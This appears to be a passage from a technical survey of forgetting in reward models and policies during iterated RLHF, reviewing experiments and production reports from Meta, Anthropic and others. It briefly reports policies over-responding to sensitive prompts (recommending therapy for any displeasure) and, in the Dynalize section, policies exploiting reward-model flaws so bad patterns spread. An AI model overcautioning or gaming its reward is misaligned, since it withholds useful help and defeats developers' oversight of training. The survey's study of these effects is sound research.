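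In earlier versions of this kind of training, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues stopped the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal, which was normally an answer's predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. With this change, the policy kept improving. The rule for updating the reward model stayed the same, so forgetting by the reward model was probably not the main cause of the collapse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a more stable policy also gives the reward model different answers to learn from.

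They also tested a version that pools all the comparisons and retrains both models from their starting checkpoints every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. This version and continuous updating also differ in how often the policy changes, so the difference between their results would not isolate the value of old comparisons. A practical disadvantage of pooling is that retraining takes more computation as the rounds get shorter.

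*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) gives theoretical support for learning from comparisons as they arrive and reports an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The theory assumes that the reward model's features stay fixed, but training the whole network changes them.

### Mixing old and new comparisons

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* that training on new comparisons alone can make a reward model worse. They started with an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data and updated it without collecting any human labels. Each new comparison paired an answer from the policy before a policy update with one from the policy afterwards, and they labelled the later answer as better. The old comparisons paired answers from the initial policy, and the original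 reward model labelled them.

A mixture of old and new comparisons worked best. With only the old comparisons, the reward model showed no significant decline, but the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 points lower on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges the answers. With only the new ones, the reward model became slightly less accurate, but the policy's performance dropped less. Shi and colleagues suggest that the old data prevented catastrophic forgetting and the new data taught the reward model to recognise better answers. The mixture may also have had the advantage of being larger.

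They tested successive reward models on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons that none of the policies had written.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| After first update | 98.3% | 63.9% | 85.1% | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| After second update | 98.2% | 66.3% | 87.8% | 95.7% | 87.0% |

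After the first update, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on reasoning but fell by up to 2.7 points in the other three categories, losses that the average doesn't show. Accuracy on safety later recovered because the second training set did less damage. Both updates started from the original reward model, so the second didn't involve a network relearning what it had lost. Shi and colleagues blame the initial losses on poor training data in areas where the policy was weak. Wrong labels are a plausible cause, because a later answer isn't always better than an earlier one. A reward model can lose a correct preference by learning from such labels, even if the queries haven't narrowed.

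The updated reward models were also better at training a different policy. Shi and colleagues used the original and updated reward models to choose training pairs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had played no part in the earlier rounds. Mistral's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. Adapting a reward model to one policy therefore doesn't always make it less useful to another. But Mistral already followed instructions well, so this result provides little evidence about how the updated reward models would score the basic mistakes of an early policy.

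Old data may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *VisExMEM* (2026) trained a model to evaluate multimodal outputs in several stages, with and without replay of earlier training examples. Omitting replay in one stage raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 70.7%, but when the next stage also omitted it, accuracy fell to 68.2%. The stages had different training objectives and did not follow a changing policy, so the results show only that replay can lower accuracy at first and still prevent a later drop.

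### When the policy ranks its own answers

In DPO, the policy itself implies a score for each answer, β × log(p / p₀), where p and p₀ are the same probabilities as in the KL penalty. Researchers can therefore test how often the policy gives the preferred answer in a comparison the higher score. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) runs this test over four rounds on a fixed set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With ordinary iterative DPO, accuracy fell significantly on honesty and harmlessness, while the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.6% to 13.1%. The rising win rate hid the loss of accuracy, as the original policies' success did in HalfCheetah.

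The paper's own method is meant to keep the kinds of features that people prefer from drifting between rounds. With it, accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on honesty and from 47% to 73% on harmlessness. If ordinary DPO started from the same figures, its accuracy on harmlessness was no better than chance to begin with, so its fall on honesty is the stronger sign of forgetting. But because the same weights both write and rank the answers, this experiment can't separate forgetting by a reward model from forgetting by the policy.

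## Measurements after a reward model is fine-tuned on new preferences

When the reward model is separate from the policy, researchers can measure overwriting without training a policy. They test the reward model on held-out comparisons before and after fine-tuning it on a different set. If accuracy falls, the loss must be in the reward model.

### A summary reward model tested before and after

In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a language reward model. They split a collection of human comparisons of Reddit summaries into two parts, one covering posts about relationships and the other covering 28 other topics, such as books, travel and cooking. They trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters for five passes through about 52,000 relationship comparisons, then for five passes through about 40,000 comparisons on the other topics, without showing it the old ones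 again.

| Reward model | Accuracy on relationship posts | Accuracy on other posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After relationship posts only | 74.4% | Not reported |
| After further training on other posts | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| The same, with a penalty on changing important weights | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Larger model trained on all the comparisons | 76.2% | 75.9% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the reward model's accuracy on relationship posts by 4.7 points, so it ranked about 2,100 fewer of the roughly 45,000 test comparisons correctly. This fits the definition of forgetting, since the old labels stayed the same. With that many comparisons, the standard error of each figure is only about 0.2 points, so the drop is too large to be sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the drop would vary between runs.

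Penalizing changes to important weights halved the forgetting and barely reduced performance on the new topics. *HPSv3++* reports a smaller drop, from 77.6% to 76.5%, in an image reward model protected by gradient projection, but gives no result for the same model without that protection.

The retrained reward model still ranked 69.7% of the relationship comparisons correctly, but it may not have retained much from its earlier training on them. Good summaries of cooking posts and relationship posts have a lot in common, so a model trained only on the other topics might have done nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a model.

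Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, give a rough idea of what such a test might find. They trained reward models on a weaker model's labels and tested them on datasets not used in training. Leaving aside the effect of the weaker labels, their figures imply that training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowers accuracy by about 5 points. If the gap between Reddit topics were that large, the fall of 4.7 points would mean that the reward model had lost nearly everything it had learned specifically about relationship posts. The gap is probably smaller, because the datasets of Le and colleagues also differed in their annotation methods and styles of answer. Their results are not evidence of forgetting, since the reward models had never learned the other datasets.

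Five more passes through the relationship comparisons might also have lowered accuracy, if the reward model had started to memorise them. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models went through the same data a second time. Cohere therefore trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but that score doesn't measure whether the second stage made it forget any of what it had learned in the first.

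Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that overwriting can happen without topics narrowing, since the new comparisons covered many more topics than the old ones. It does not show whether overwriting would increase or decrease if the new queries came from an increasingly uniform policy.

### What happened to the policy

Zhang and colleagues also trained small policies against these reward models, first on relationship posts and then on other posts. The gold reward model was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the comparisons. With ordinary training, the first stage raised the average gold score on relationship posts from 1.50 to 2.63. The table shows how much each policy's score on relationship posts changed during the second stage.

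| Reward model in the second stage | Policy training | Change on relationship posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | Ordinary | −0.144 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | Ordinary | −0.080 |
| Retrained on all the comparisons | Retrained on both kinds of post | −0.061 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | CPPO | +0.16 |

The policies in the first two rows differ only in their reward models. The policy with the better-preserved reward model lost just over half as much as the other, and the difference is larger than the reported spread of either result. This is some of the best evidence that protecting a reward model from overwriting helps the policy keep what it has learned.

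It is less clear how the protection helped. In the second stage the policy summarised only the other posts, so the reward model never scored a relationship summary, and its errors on those summaries could not have affected the policy directly. Perhaps the penalty kept the reward model from changing as much in what it rewarded across all summaries.

The way the policy was trained mattered even more. CPPO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, gives more weight to answers with high scores or high probabilities and penalises the policy for moving away from good answers it already gives. With the same protected reward model, CPPO turned a loss of 0.080 into a gain of 0.16, an improvement nearly four times as large as the one from protecting the reward model.

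One example also suggests that the policy may be forgetting. A woman wrote that her boyfriend always spent his free time with his friends. After plain fine-tuning of the reward model and ordinary policy training, the policy's summary described a man who no longer wanted to spend time with "his boyfriend". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, because the word "boyfriend" is common in relationship posts and almost absent from other posts. But a policy can start misusing a word even if the reward model would still give the garbled summary a low score.

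### Teaching a robot a new style

*FLoRA* uses the term *catastrophic reward forgetting* for cases in which adapting a reward model to new preferences badly damages the reward it learned earlier. The researchers used a simulated robot arm and a reward model that had learned from 5,000 comparisons to reward closing a drawer. They then added 200 comparisons from a simulated user who still wanted the arm to close the drawer, but also wanted it to approach from the right. They computed the new labels from the original reward plus a penalty for being on the left, with about 10% errors.

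Ordinary fine-tuning, or *full fine-tuning*, changes all the reward model's weights using only the new comparisons. Afterward, the reward model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side, but might push against the table instead of the drawer. The researchers compared full fine-tuning with three alternatives.

*Co-training* uses the old comparisons along with the new ones. *Data augmentation* uses a method called SURF, which cuts the labelled clips into shorter ones and adds new pairs that the reward model can already label with confidence. The researchers' own method uses *low-rank adapters*. These leave the original weights frozen and add a small correction to each hidden layer:

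output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input and W its original weights. A reduces the input to 16 numbers in these experiments, and B expands them to the size of the layer's output. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W contains 65,536 weights, while A and B together contain 8,192. B starts at zero, so the reward model's scores are unchanged when training begins, and removing the adapter later restores them exactly. But while the adapter is in use, even a small correction can change how the reward model ranks old behaviour.

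The researchers measured how well the resulting policies performed the original task and followed the new style. In the drawer and button tasks, the best possible style return is 0. In the walking task, the new style is to hold the body high. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Task and new comparisons | Return measured | Adapters | Data augmentation | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
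| Closing a drawer (200) | Original task | 3,576 | 3,506 | 2,432 | 2,971 |
| | New style | −94 | −126 | −29 | −18 |
| Closing a drawer (400) | Original task | 4,622 | 4,203 | 3,663 | 3,412 |
| | New style | −3.9 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −10.7 |
| Pressing a button (200) | Original task | 1,044 | 738 | 1,035 | 210 |
| | New style | −13 | −21 | −4.9 | −22 |
| Walking (50) | Original task | 482 | 577 | 561 | 328 |
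| | New style | 633 | 775 | 826 | 722 |

The complete results cover six tasks with two amounts of feedback each. On the original task, full fine-tuning did worse than adapters in all 12 settings and worse than co-training in 11 of them. The simulated policies started from scratch and had no earlier skills to forget, so the reward model is the likely cause of the worse results. In the button task, the policy trained after full fine-tuning with 200 comparisons did so badly that it did not learn the new style well either.

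The drawer task with 200 comparisons is one of the weaker examples of adapters reducing forgetting, because the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning on the original task is smaller than the variation between runs. Full fine-tuning also did much better on the new style, so adapters may have preserved the original reward partly by learning less. In a separate test with the simulated cheetah, giving the adapter more weight improved performance on the new style but worsened it on the original task. This trade-off can't explain the drawer results with 400 comparisons, where adapters did better than full fine-tuning on both the original task and the new style.

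Co-training did worse than adapters on the original task in 11 of the 12 settings, but better on the new style in 7. Having the old comparisons helped less than might be expected, possibly because co-training still changes every weight, so the reward model can overfit the new comparisons even with old ones in the mix. Co-training also requires that developers still have the old data.

#### How far the reward moved

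For the drawer task, the researchers also measured the EPIC distance between each adapted reward and the original. It was 0.216 with adapters, 0.257 with data augmentation, 0.311 with co-training and 0.327 with full fine-tuning. This is the expected order, but a smaller distance is not always better, because the user had added a preference about the side of approach and even a perfectly adapted reward would differ from the original. The distances therefore include both unwanted forgetting and changes the user asked for.

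*FLoRA* does not report the adapted reward models' accuracy on the original comparisons, or the returns of policies trained on the unadapted reward model. The results therefore rank the methods but don't show how much performance each one lost.

#### Tests on real robots

The researchers also tested three of the methods on Spot, a four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person. They used 100 new comparisons to teach it to stay on one side. Each method had 20 trials, and a trial counted as a success if the robot came within half a metre of its goal.

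| Method | Successful trials | Trials with a near collision | Average distance from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapters | 65% | 10% | 0.59 m |
| Data augmentation | 75% | 40% | 1.13 m |
| Full fine-tuning | 10% | 20% | 0.61 m |

Full fine-tuning looks worse by success rate than by distance to the goal. On average, the robot came almost as close to its goal after full fine-tuning as with adapters, so many of the failures must have been near misses. The difference between 65% and 75% is only two trials, but data augmentation led to many more near collisions.

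The researchers trained a robot arm to close a real drawer slowly. Over six trials, the arm pushed the drawer in by an average of 2.6 cm with adapters, 1.4 cm with data augmentation and 0.05 cm after full fine-tuning. No method closed it completely, because the real spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

### Two goals in sequence, without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also allows measurements before and after new training, because a policy's probabilities define an *implicit reward*. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, solved for r, gives the score from the earlier DPO tests, β × log(p / p₀), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two answers, which leaves

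implicit gap = β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]

If β is 0.3 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the reward gap is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into a predicted 60% chance that a person prefers A. Researchers can calculate this for any stored pair of answers without generating new text from the policy.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used this to test an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on two goals in turn. They trained only low-rank adapters, and the second stage continued from the first stage's adapter. They used the original Llama model as p₀ in every test, so the results before and after the second stage are on the same scale. The *margin* is the average implicit gap between preferred and rejected answers, and accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive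 gap. The margin starts at a neutral value of 0, and accuracy at 50%. The table shows how both changed on the earlier goal during training on the later one.

| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy on the earlier goal | Margin on the earlier goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.925 → 0.707 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.731 → 0.228 |
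| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.048 → 3.776 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.925 → 0.720 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.071 → 16.930 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.622 → 1.230 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.195 → 15.114 |
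| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.331 → 13.114 |

HH-RLHF contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. In these runs β was 0.3, so a harmlessness margin of 0.925 means that, on a typical pair, training multiplied the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by about 22. This factor fell to about 11 after helpfulness training. When helpfulness was trained first, its factor fell from about 11 to 2 after harmlessness training.

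The two goals partly conflicted. After training on harmlessness alone, accuracy on helpfulness was 38.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and later helpfulness training raised it to 57.8%. When helpfulness training came first, accuracy on harmlessness was 41.1% and rose to 59.7% after harmlessness training. Some of the forgetting may therefore have come with a useful correction. For example, a policy that has learned to favour refusals everywhere will rank many harmlessness pairs correctly but misrank helpful answers, and correcting this could lower its accuracy on harmlessness.

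In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference for harmless answers was much stronger to begin with, and helpfulness training did not weaken it. When harmlessness was trained second, the average margin on helpfulness nearly doubled while accuracy fell by about 10 points. This can happen if a minority of margins grow a lot while many small ones become negative, so the average margin alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

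Training the reward model on honesty, the later UltraFeedback goal, improved its accuracy on instruction following, the earlier one. The two goals reward much the same answers, since training on instruction following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

#### How this compares with repeated feedback on one goal

Most of these experiments introduce a new goal, whereas iterated RLHF usually repeats the same one. If labellers apply the same standard in every round, new labels shouldn't conflict with old ones as helpfulness and harmlessness did. Later training may then reinforce earlier preferences, as in the UltraFeedback case. But later queries can also leave out whole kinds of comparison, such as honest answers against invented references. Neither the robot experiments nor those of Bhandari and colleagues narrow the comparisons in this way while keeping the goal the same,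 so the size of their losses is a poor guide to the effect of narrowing.

As in the earlier DPO tests, forgetting by the policy could also explain the losses that Bhandari and colleagues measured.

#### Which preferences changed, and why

The averages combine gains and losses. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved on another measure, the difference in average log-probability per token. The losses were largest among the pairs that the policy had ranked most confidently. This could be partly regression to the mean, since pairs with unusually large gaps tend to have gaps closer to the average when measured again. But in UltraFeedback the pairs ranked most confidently gained the most, so regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation.

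To look for a cause of the losses, Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of the two goals during the second stage. If training on the new goal directly opposed the old one, the cosine of this angle would be close to −1. The average cosines were between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause. They suggest that the weights may drift in ways that damage old preferences indirectly, or that the policy may lose them because it is no longer trained on the old data. They consider this evidence suggestive, partly because it covers only the adapter's weights.

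Noise could also make the gradients look less opposed than they are. In the earlier example of a reward model with two weights, the cosine is −0.6 as soon as training on C and D begins to disturb the ranking of A and B. A language model's gradients come from small batches of examples and vary a lot from one batch to the next. If only a tenth of each gradient's length came from a direction that all batches shared, and the rest were unrelated noise, a true cosine of −0.6 would appear as −0.006. That is close to the measured averages, which were −0.004 for helpfulness and −0.007 for harmlessness.

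## What developers report from production training

Companies have run this loop with human labellers, and with more comparisons and larger models than most of the experiments so far. Their reports show which comparisons they kept and describe a few regressions, but rarely establish what caused them, because the prompts, the labellers, the reward model and the policy usually all changed between versions.

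### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected comparisons in three stages. The last stage ran for about five weeks, with new models roughly every week.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Harmlessness share of all comparisons so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early models | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Mostly the best of 16 answers, picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 31% |
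| Successive RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 | 27% |

Anthropic collected almost no new harmlessness comparisons after the first stage. Because it pooled all its comparisons, later data could dilute the early ones but not replace them, and the dilution was mild. The ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons rose from about 1 to 2.7, whereas a tenfold shift in weighting toward harmlessness had lowered the largest reward model's performance on helpfulness by only 1.5%.

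Bai and colleagues offer several reasons why their final reward model was less accurate on the latest comparisons (67%) than on the earliest (74%). Good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contains fewer of them, and their scores are closer together. The labels may have changed too, since the researchers think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

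Earlier, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this partly to how they collected harmlessness data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so the conversations rarely contained a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The reward model had never learned what such a reply looks like, so this was not a case of forgetting.

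Anthropic partly fixed the problem by giving the policy a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, without filling the gap in the reward model's data. Because a fix can work without correcting the original cause, this result is weak evidence of what the cause was.

### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta collected many more comparisons for its Llama 2 chat model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons about helpfulness and safety, collected in 14 weekly batches. Later batches were much larger, partly because Meta had added annotators.

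| Batch | Comparisons | Share of all batches when it arrived | Share of all batches at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,561 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 49,375 | 36% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 136,729 | 21% | 9.6% |
| 14 | 249,356 | 18% | 18% |

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each used all of Meta's comparisons for its own goal, plus some for the other goal and some from public datasets, including Anthropic's. Both models started from the weights of a chat model and went through the data once. As at Anthropic, the main risk to early preferences was dilution, but the dilution was much greater at Meta. By the end, the first batch made up only one comparison in 255.

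The public datasets may have offset some of this, since they contained answers from many other models. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that these data did harm, and kept them in the hope that the reward models would generalise better and be harder to exploit.

Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch, as a complete accuracy table requires, but the published results combine the batches. The final helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, and the final safety model on 64.5% of safety comparisons. Accuracy kept improving as Meta added each week's data to the training set. This is mildly reassuring, but combined accuracy can rise while accuracy on the first few batches falls.

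Even a breakdown by batch would need care, because the comparisons became harder. Annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was, and the final helpfulness model's accuracy depended heavily on that rating:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

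As the chat model improved, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of clear wins fell. Suppose an early batch was split evenly among the four ratings, while a late one contained 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the clearest wins to the near-ties. With the accuracies above, the reward model would score 66% on the early batch and 62% on the late one. A developer who looked only at each new batch's overall accuracy might conclude that the reward model was getting worse, although it ranked every type of pair as well as before.

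### The version that was worse at rhyming

The Llama 2 report also describes a regression. Until its fourth version, Meta trained the chat model only by *rejection sampling*. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the next version learned to imitate the picks. Through version 3, each version learned only from the previous version's answers.

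Touvron and colleagues noticed that version 3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing rhyming poems. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training samples, and they report that this solved the problem. They judged the decline by reading the model's answers and give no figures for it or for the recovery.

Meta narrowed and then broadened the set of answers that the *policy* imitated. The reward model trained on a separate collection of comparisons, which accumulated from batch to batch. The episode is therefore evidence about how to choose a policy's training samples, but only weak evidence about whether reward models forget.

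The problem may not have been forgetting by the policy's network either. According to the report, each new version started again from the base model, so version 3's training would not have overwritten anything version 2 had learned. The problem would be closer to discarding data, since version 3 never trained on the rhyming poems that version 1 had written.

A shortage of rhyming poems among version 2's answers would be enough to explain the decline. If only 5% of its poems rhymed and the reward model chose the best of 10, about 60% of prompts would have no rhyming poem to choose. On those prompts, the next version would get an unrhymed poem to imitate, however highly the reward model scored rhyme. With 30 poems per prompt, 21% of prompts would still have no rhyming poem.

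The reward model could also have contributed, because it selected the answers used for training. If it had started to score rhyming poems too low, it would have rejected them even when version 2 wrote them. The success of the fix doesn't rule this out. Earlier reward models had already selected the best of the older answers, and if Meta reused those selections, the fix restored the effect of the earlier models' scoring as well as the poems.

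Meta's overall measurements showed little sign of a problem. The chat model overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after version 3, according to Meta's own reward models. To check that the new version was no worse than the previous one, Meta also had both write answers for the next round of comparisons. This is a sensible test for a general decline, and it keeps some older behaviour in the queries, but it can easily miss a decline on a narrow set of prompts. If 1% of prompts ask for poems and the new version wins 55% of comparisons on everything else, losing every poem comparison lowers its overall win rate only to 54.5%.

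### Different data for the reward model and the policy

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of feedback. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches. Those batches contained answers from the best recent models, so they were closer to what the policy being trained would write.

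Liu and colleagues later found that a similar division worked best in their small experiments. Meta's report doesn't compare this arrangement with any other, so it doesn't show how much the old preference comparisons helped.

Meta did remove close comparisons, keeping only those in which annotators called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". If close comparisons became more common over time, as they had for Llama 2, this rule removed a larger share of the later data and so slowed the dilution of the early comparisons. The two answers in each pair also came from different models, so the queries would not have depended on a single policy.

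The report describes two regressions with clearer causes than the loss of rhyming. In the first, Meta fine-tuned the model on example answers with only short prompts, and the model became significantly worse at handling long documents, which it had learned to do in pretraining. Of the mixtures Meta tested, one with 0.1% long examples gave the best results across short and long tasks. Training on short comparisons with DPO didn't cause this problem as long as the earlier fine-tuning had gone well, possibly because DPO involved fewer updates.

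The other regression came from a filter on coding examples. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade the examples and kept only those with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed many of the hardest problems. Meta revised some of the hard examples until they passed the filter, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

In both cases, the cause was a gap in the policy's training examples, not forgetting by the reward model. Meta could identify the cause with some confidence because it could test a specific change in the data. The Llama 2 report describes no comparable test for rhyming.

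### Reports from 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel*, a report on a social chatbot from Meta, comes closer to providing the record needed to detect forgetting. It covers 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before launch. Meta evaluated them using A/B tests of user engagement, human comparisons and measurements of the reward models. It also tracked failure modes, rule violations and needless refusals. Separate measures like these can show that an earlier fault has returned even when an average hides it.

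The reward model's score on the oldest batch rose 1.7 points over three retrainings, each on all the data collected so far. This is the best production evidence here on whether reward models forget. It suggests that pooling old and new data can preserve, and even improve, performance on early preferences while a product keeps changing. However, the result covers only one type of comparison, and there was no matching reward model trained only on new comparisons.

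Developers can also correct a reward model's mistakes without relying only on its weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Dynalize in clinical counselling and creative writing. During policy training, a language model periodically reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. Without the penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell, and some of the bad patterns spread to most answers.

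The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found. The reward model may never have learned to penalise those behaviours reliably, so this doesn't show that it had forgotten anything. But a written penalty stays in place when the reward model's weights change, and it gives developers a record of known faults to test for in later versions.

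### Could the policy have forgotten by itself?

A policy can lose an ability while its reward model stays accurate. Three studies reach different conclusions about how readily policies forget during reinforcement learning. All three based rewards on checks of whether the policy had succeeded, not on a reward model trained on human preferences, so the forgetting they measured must have been in the policy.

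In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by reinforcement learning and some on example answers, and compared how much each had forgotten for a given level of success on the new task. They measured the language models' forgetting on six general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while training on examples lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

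*Retaining by Doing* found a similar pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic reasoning, then tested on the other tasks. The tests included two safety datasets, which are especially relevant because losing safe behaviour is one way a corrected fault could return.

#### Why the source of the answers matters

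Both papers attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of answers the policy already gives, so it tends to find a solution to the new task that is close to the original policy. Training on examples written by someone else can move the policy much further.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained policy, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image experiment. In the image experiment, a network that could recognise clothing and digits was trained further to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could succeed in many ways. It forgot less about clothing after reinforcement learning than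 after training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels. It forgot even less after training on the correct labels that required the smallest change in the policy.

In *Retaining by Doing*, sampling examples once from the starting model did not protect enough against forgetting, even when all the examples were correct. Sampling new examples at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence changed little even without a KL penalty.

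These findings make the policy a more plausible source of Llama 2's regression, because Meta's rejection sampling was closer to training on examples than to ordinary reinforcement learning. Meta collected a fixed set of answers from the previous version of the model and trained the next version to imitate them. If the next version started from the base model, the answers did not come from the model being trained.

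Reinforcement learning may also do less to protect a policy's old abilities once the policy has narrowed. *Retaining by Doing* includes a simulation in which one bell curve represents an old ability and another a new task. When the policy could form only a single bell curve, reaching a gain of 0.9 on the new task reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and by 0.64 under training on examples. When the policy could form two curves, reinforcement learning left the old one largely intact, while training on examples reduced the overlap by 0.12. Language models are probably closer to the second case, but a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time may be closer to the first.

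#### Five tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that vision-language models of three sizes got substantially worse at earlier tasks as they were trained on new ones, under reinforcement learning as well as under training on examples. The models were trained on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts, one after another, with 1,400 to 8,000 examples per task. The datasets were released between May and October 2025 and chosen because the original model did poorly on them. The usual KL penalty did not prevent the decline, and it made new tasks harder to learn.

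The results probably differ because the studies tested different kinds of old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* mainly tested general abilities that the models had before the experiment. Luo and colleagues tested skills that the models had only just learned, which later training may disturb more easily. In iterated RLHF, a correction from the previous round is also recently learned, so Luo and colleagues' result is relevant even though their tasks were quite different.

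In another way, their experiment is harsher than iterated RLHF, where prompts often stay similar from round to round. Under their theory, a KL penalty on current prompts protects old behaviour better when old and new prompts are similar, but it still guarantees little for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, an average KL divergence of only 0.0001 per token on the old prompts allows average reward to fall by up to 0.22, though the actual loss could be far smaller.

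NVIDIA's experience supports the more optimistic view. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by RLHF first, then by reinforcement learning on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering in turn. They repeated the benchmarks after every stage and found that later stages rarely lowered earlier results and sometimes improved them. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.9 on ArenaHard, 17.9 points higher than before any reinforcement learning. The preference training therefore seems to have survived the later stages fairly well on average, though benchmark averages would not necessarily reveal the loss of something as specific as rhyming.

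A returning fault in a production model could still come from the policy, even if its developers used only reinforcement learning.

### Finding the cause of a regression

A production report usually compares one released version with the next. Between Llama 2's versions, Meta collected new comparisons, asked for harder prompts and trained better reward models. It also changed how it chose training samples, and after version 4 it added a second training algorithm. Any of these changes could have affected rhyming, alone or in combination. The recovery is as hard to attribute as the decline, because the other changes continued while Meta brought back the older samples. For Llama 3, Meta also averaged the weights of models from several experiments at each stage, which would make it even harder to trace a fault to one experiment.

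Developers could rule out many explanations by saving each version of both models and logging a few measurements.

| Measurement | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Every saved reward model's accuracy on each batch's held-out comparisons | Whether the reward model lost preferences it had learned |
| Current labellers' choices on a sample of the old pairs | Whether the preferences themselves changed |
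| Every saved policy's answers to one fixed set of prompts | When a fault returned and how common it was |
| The share of the policy's training samples that contain the fault or ability | Whether those samples had narrowed |
| Old and new reward models' scores for the same stored answers | Whether the new reward model would favour the fault |

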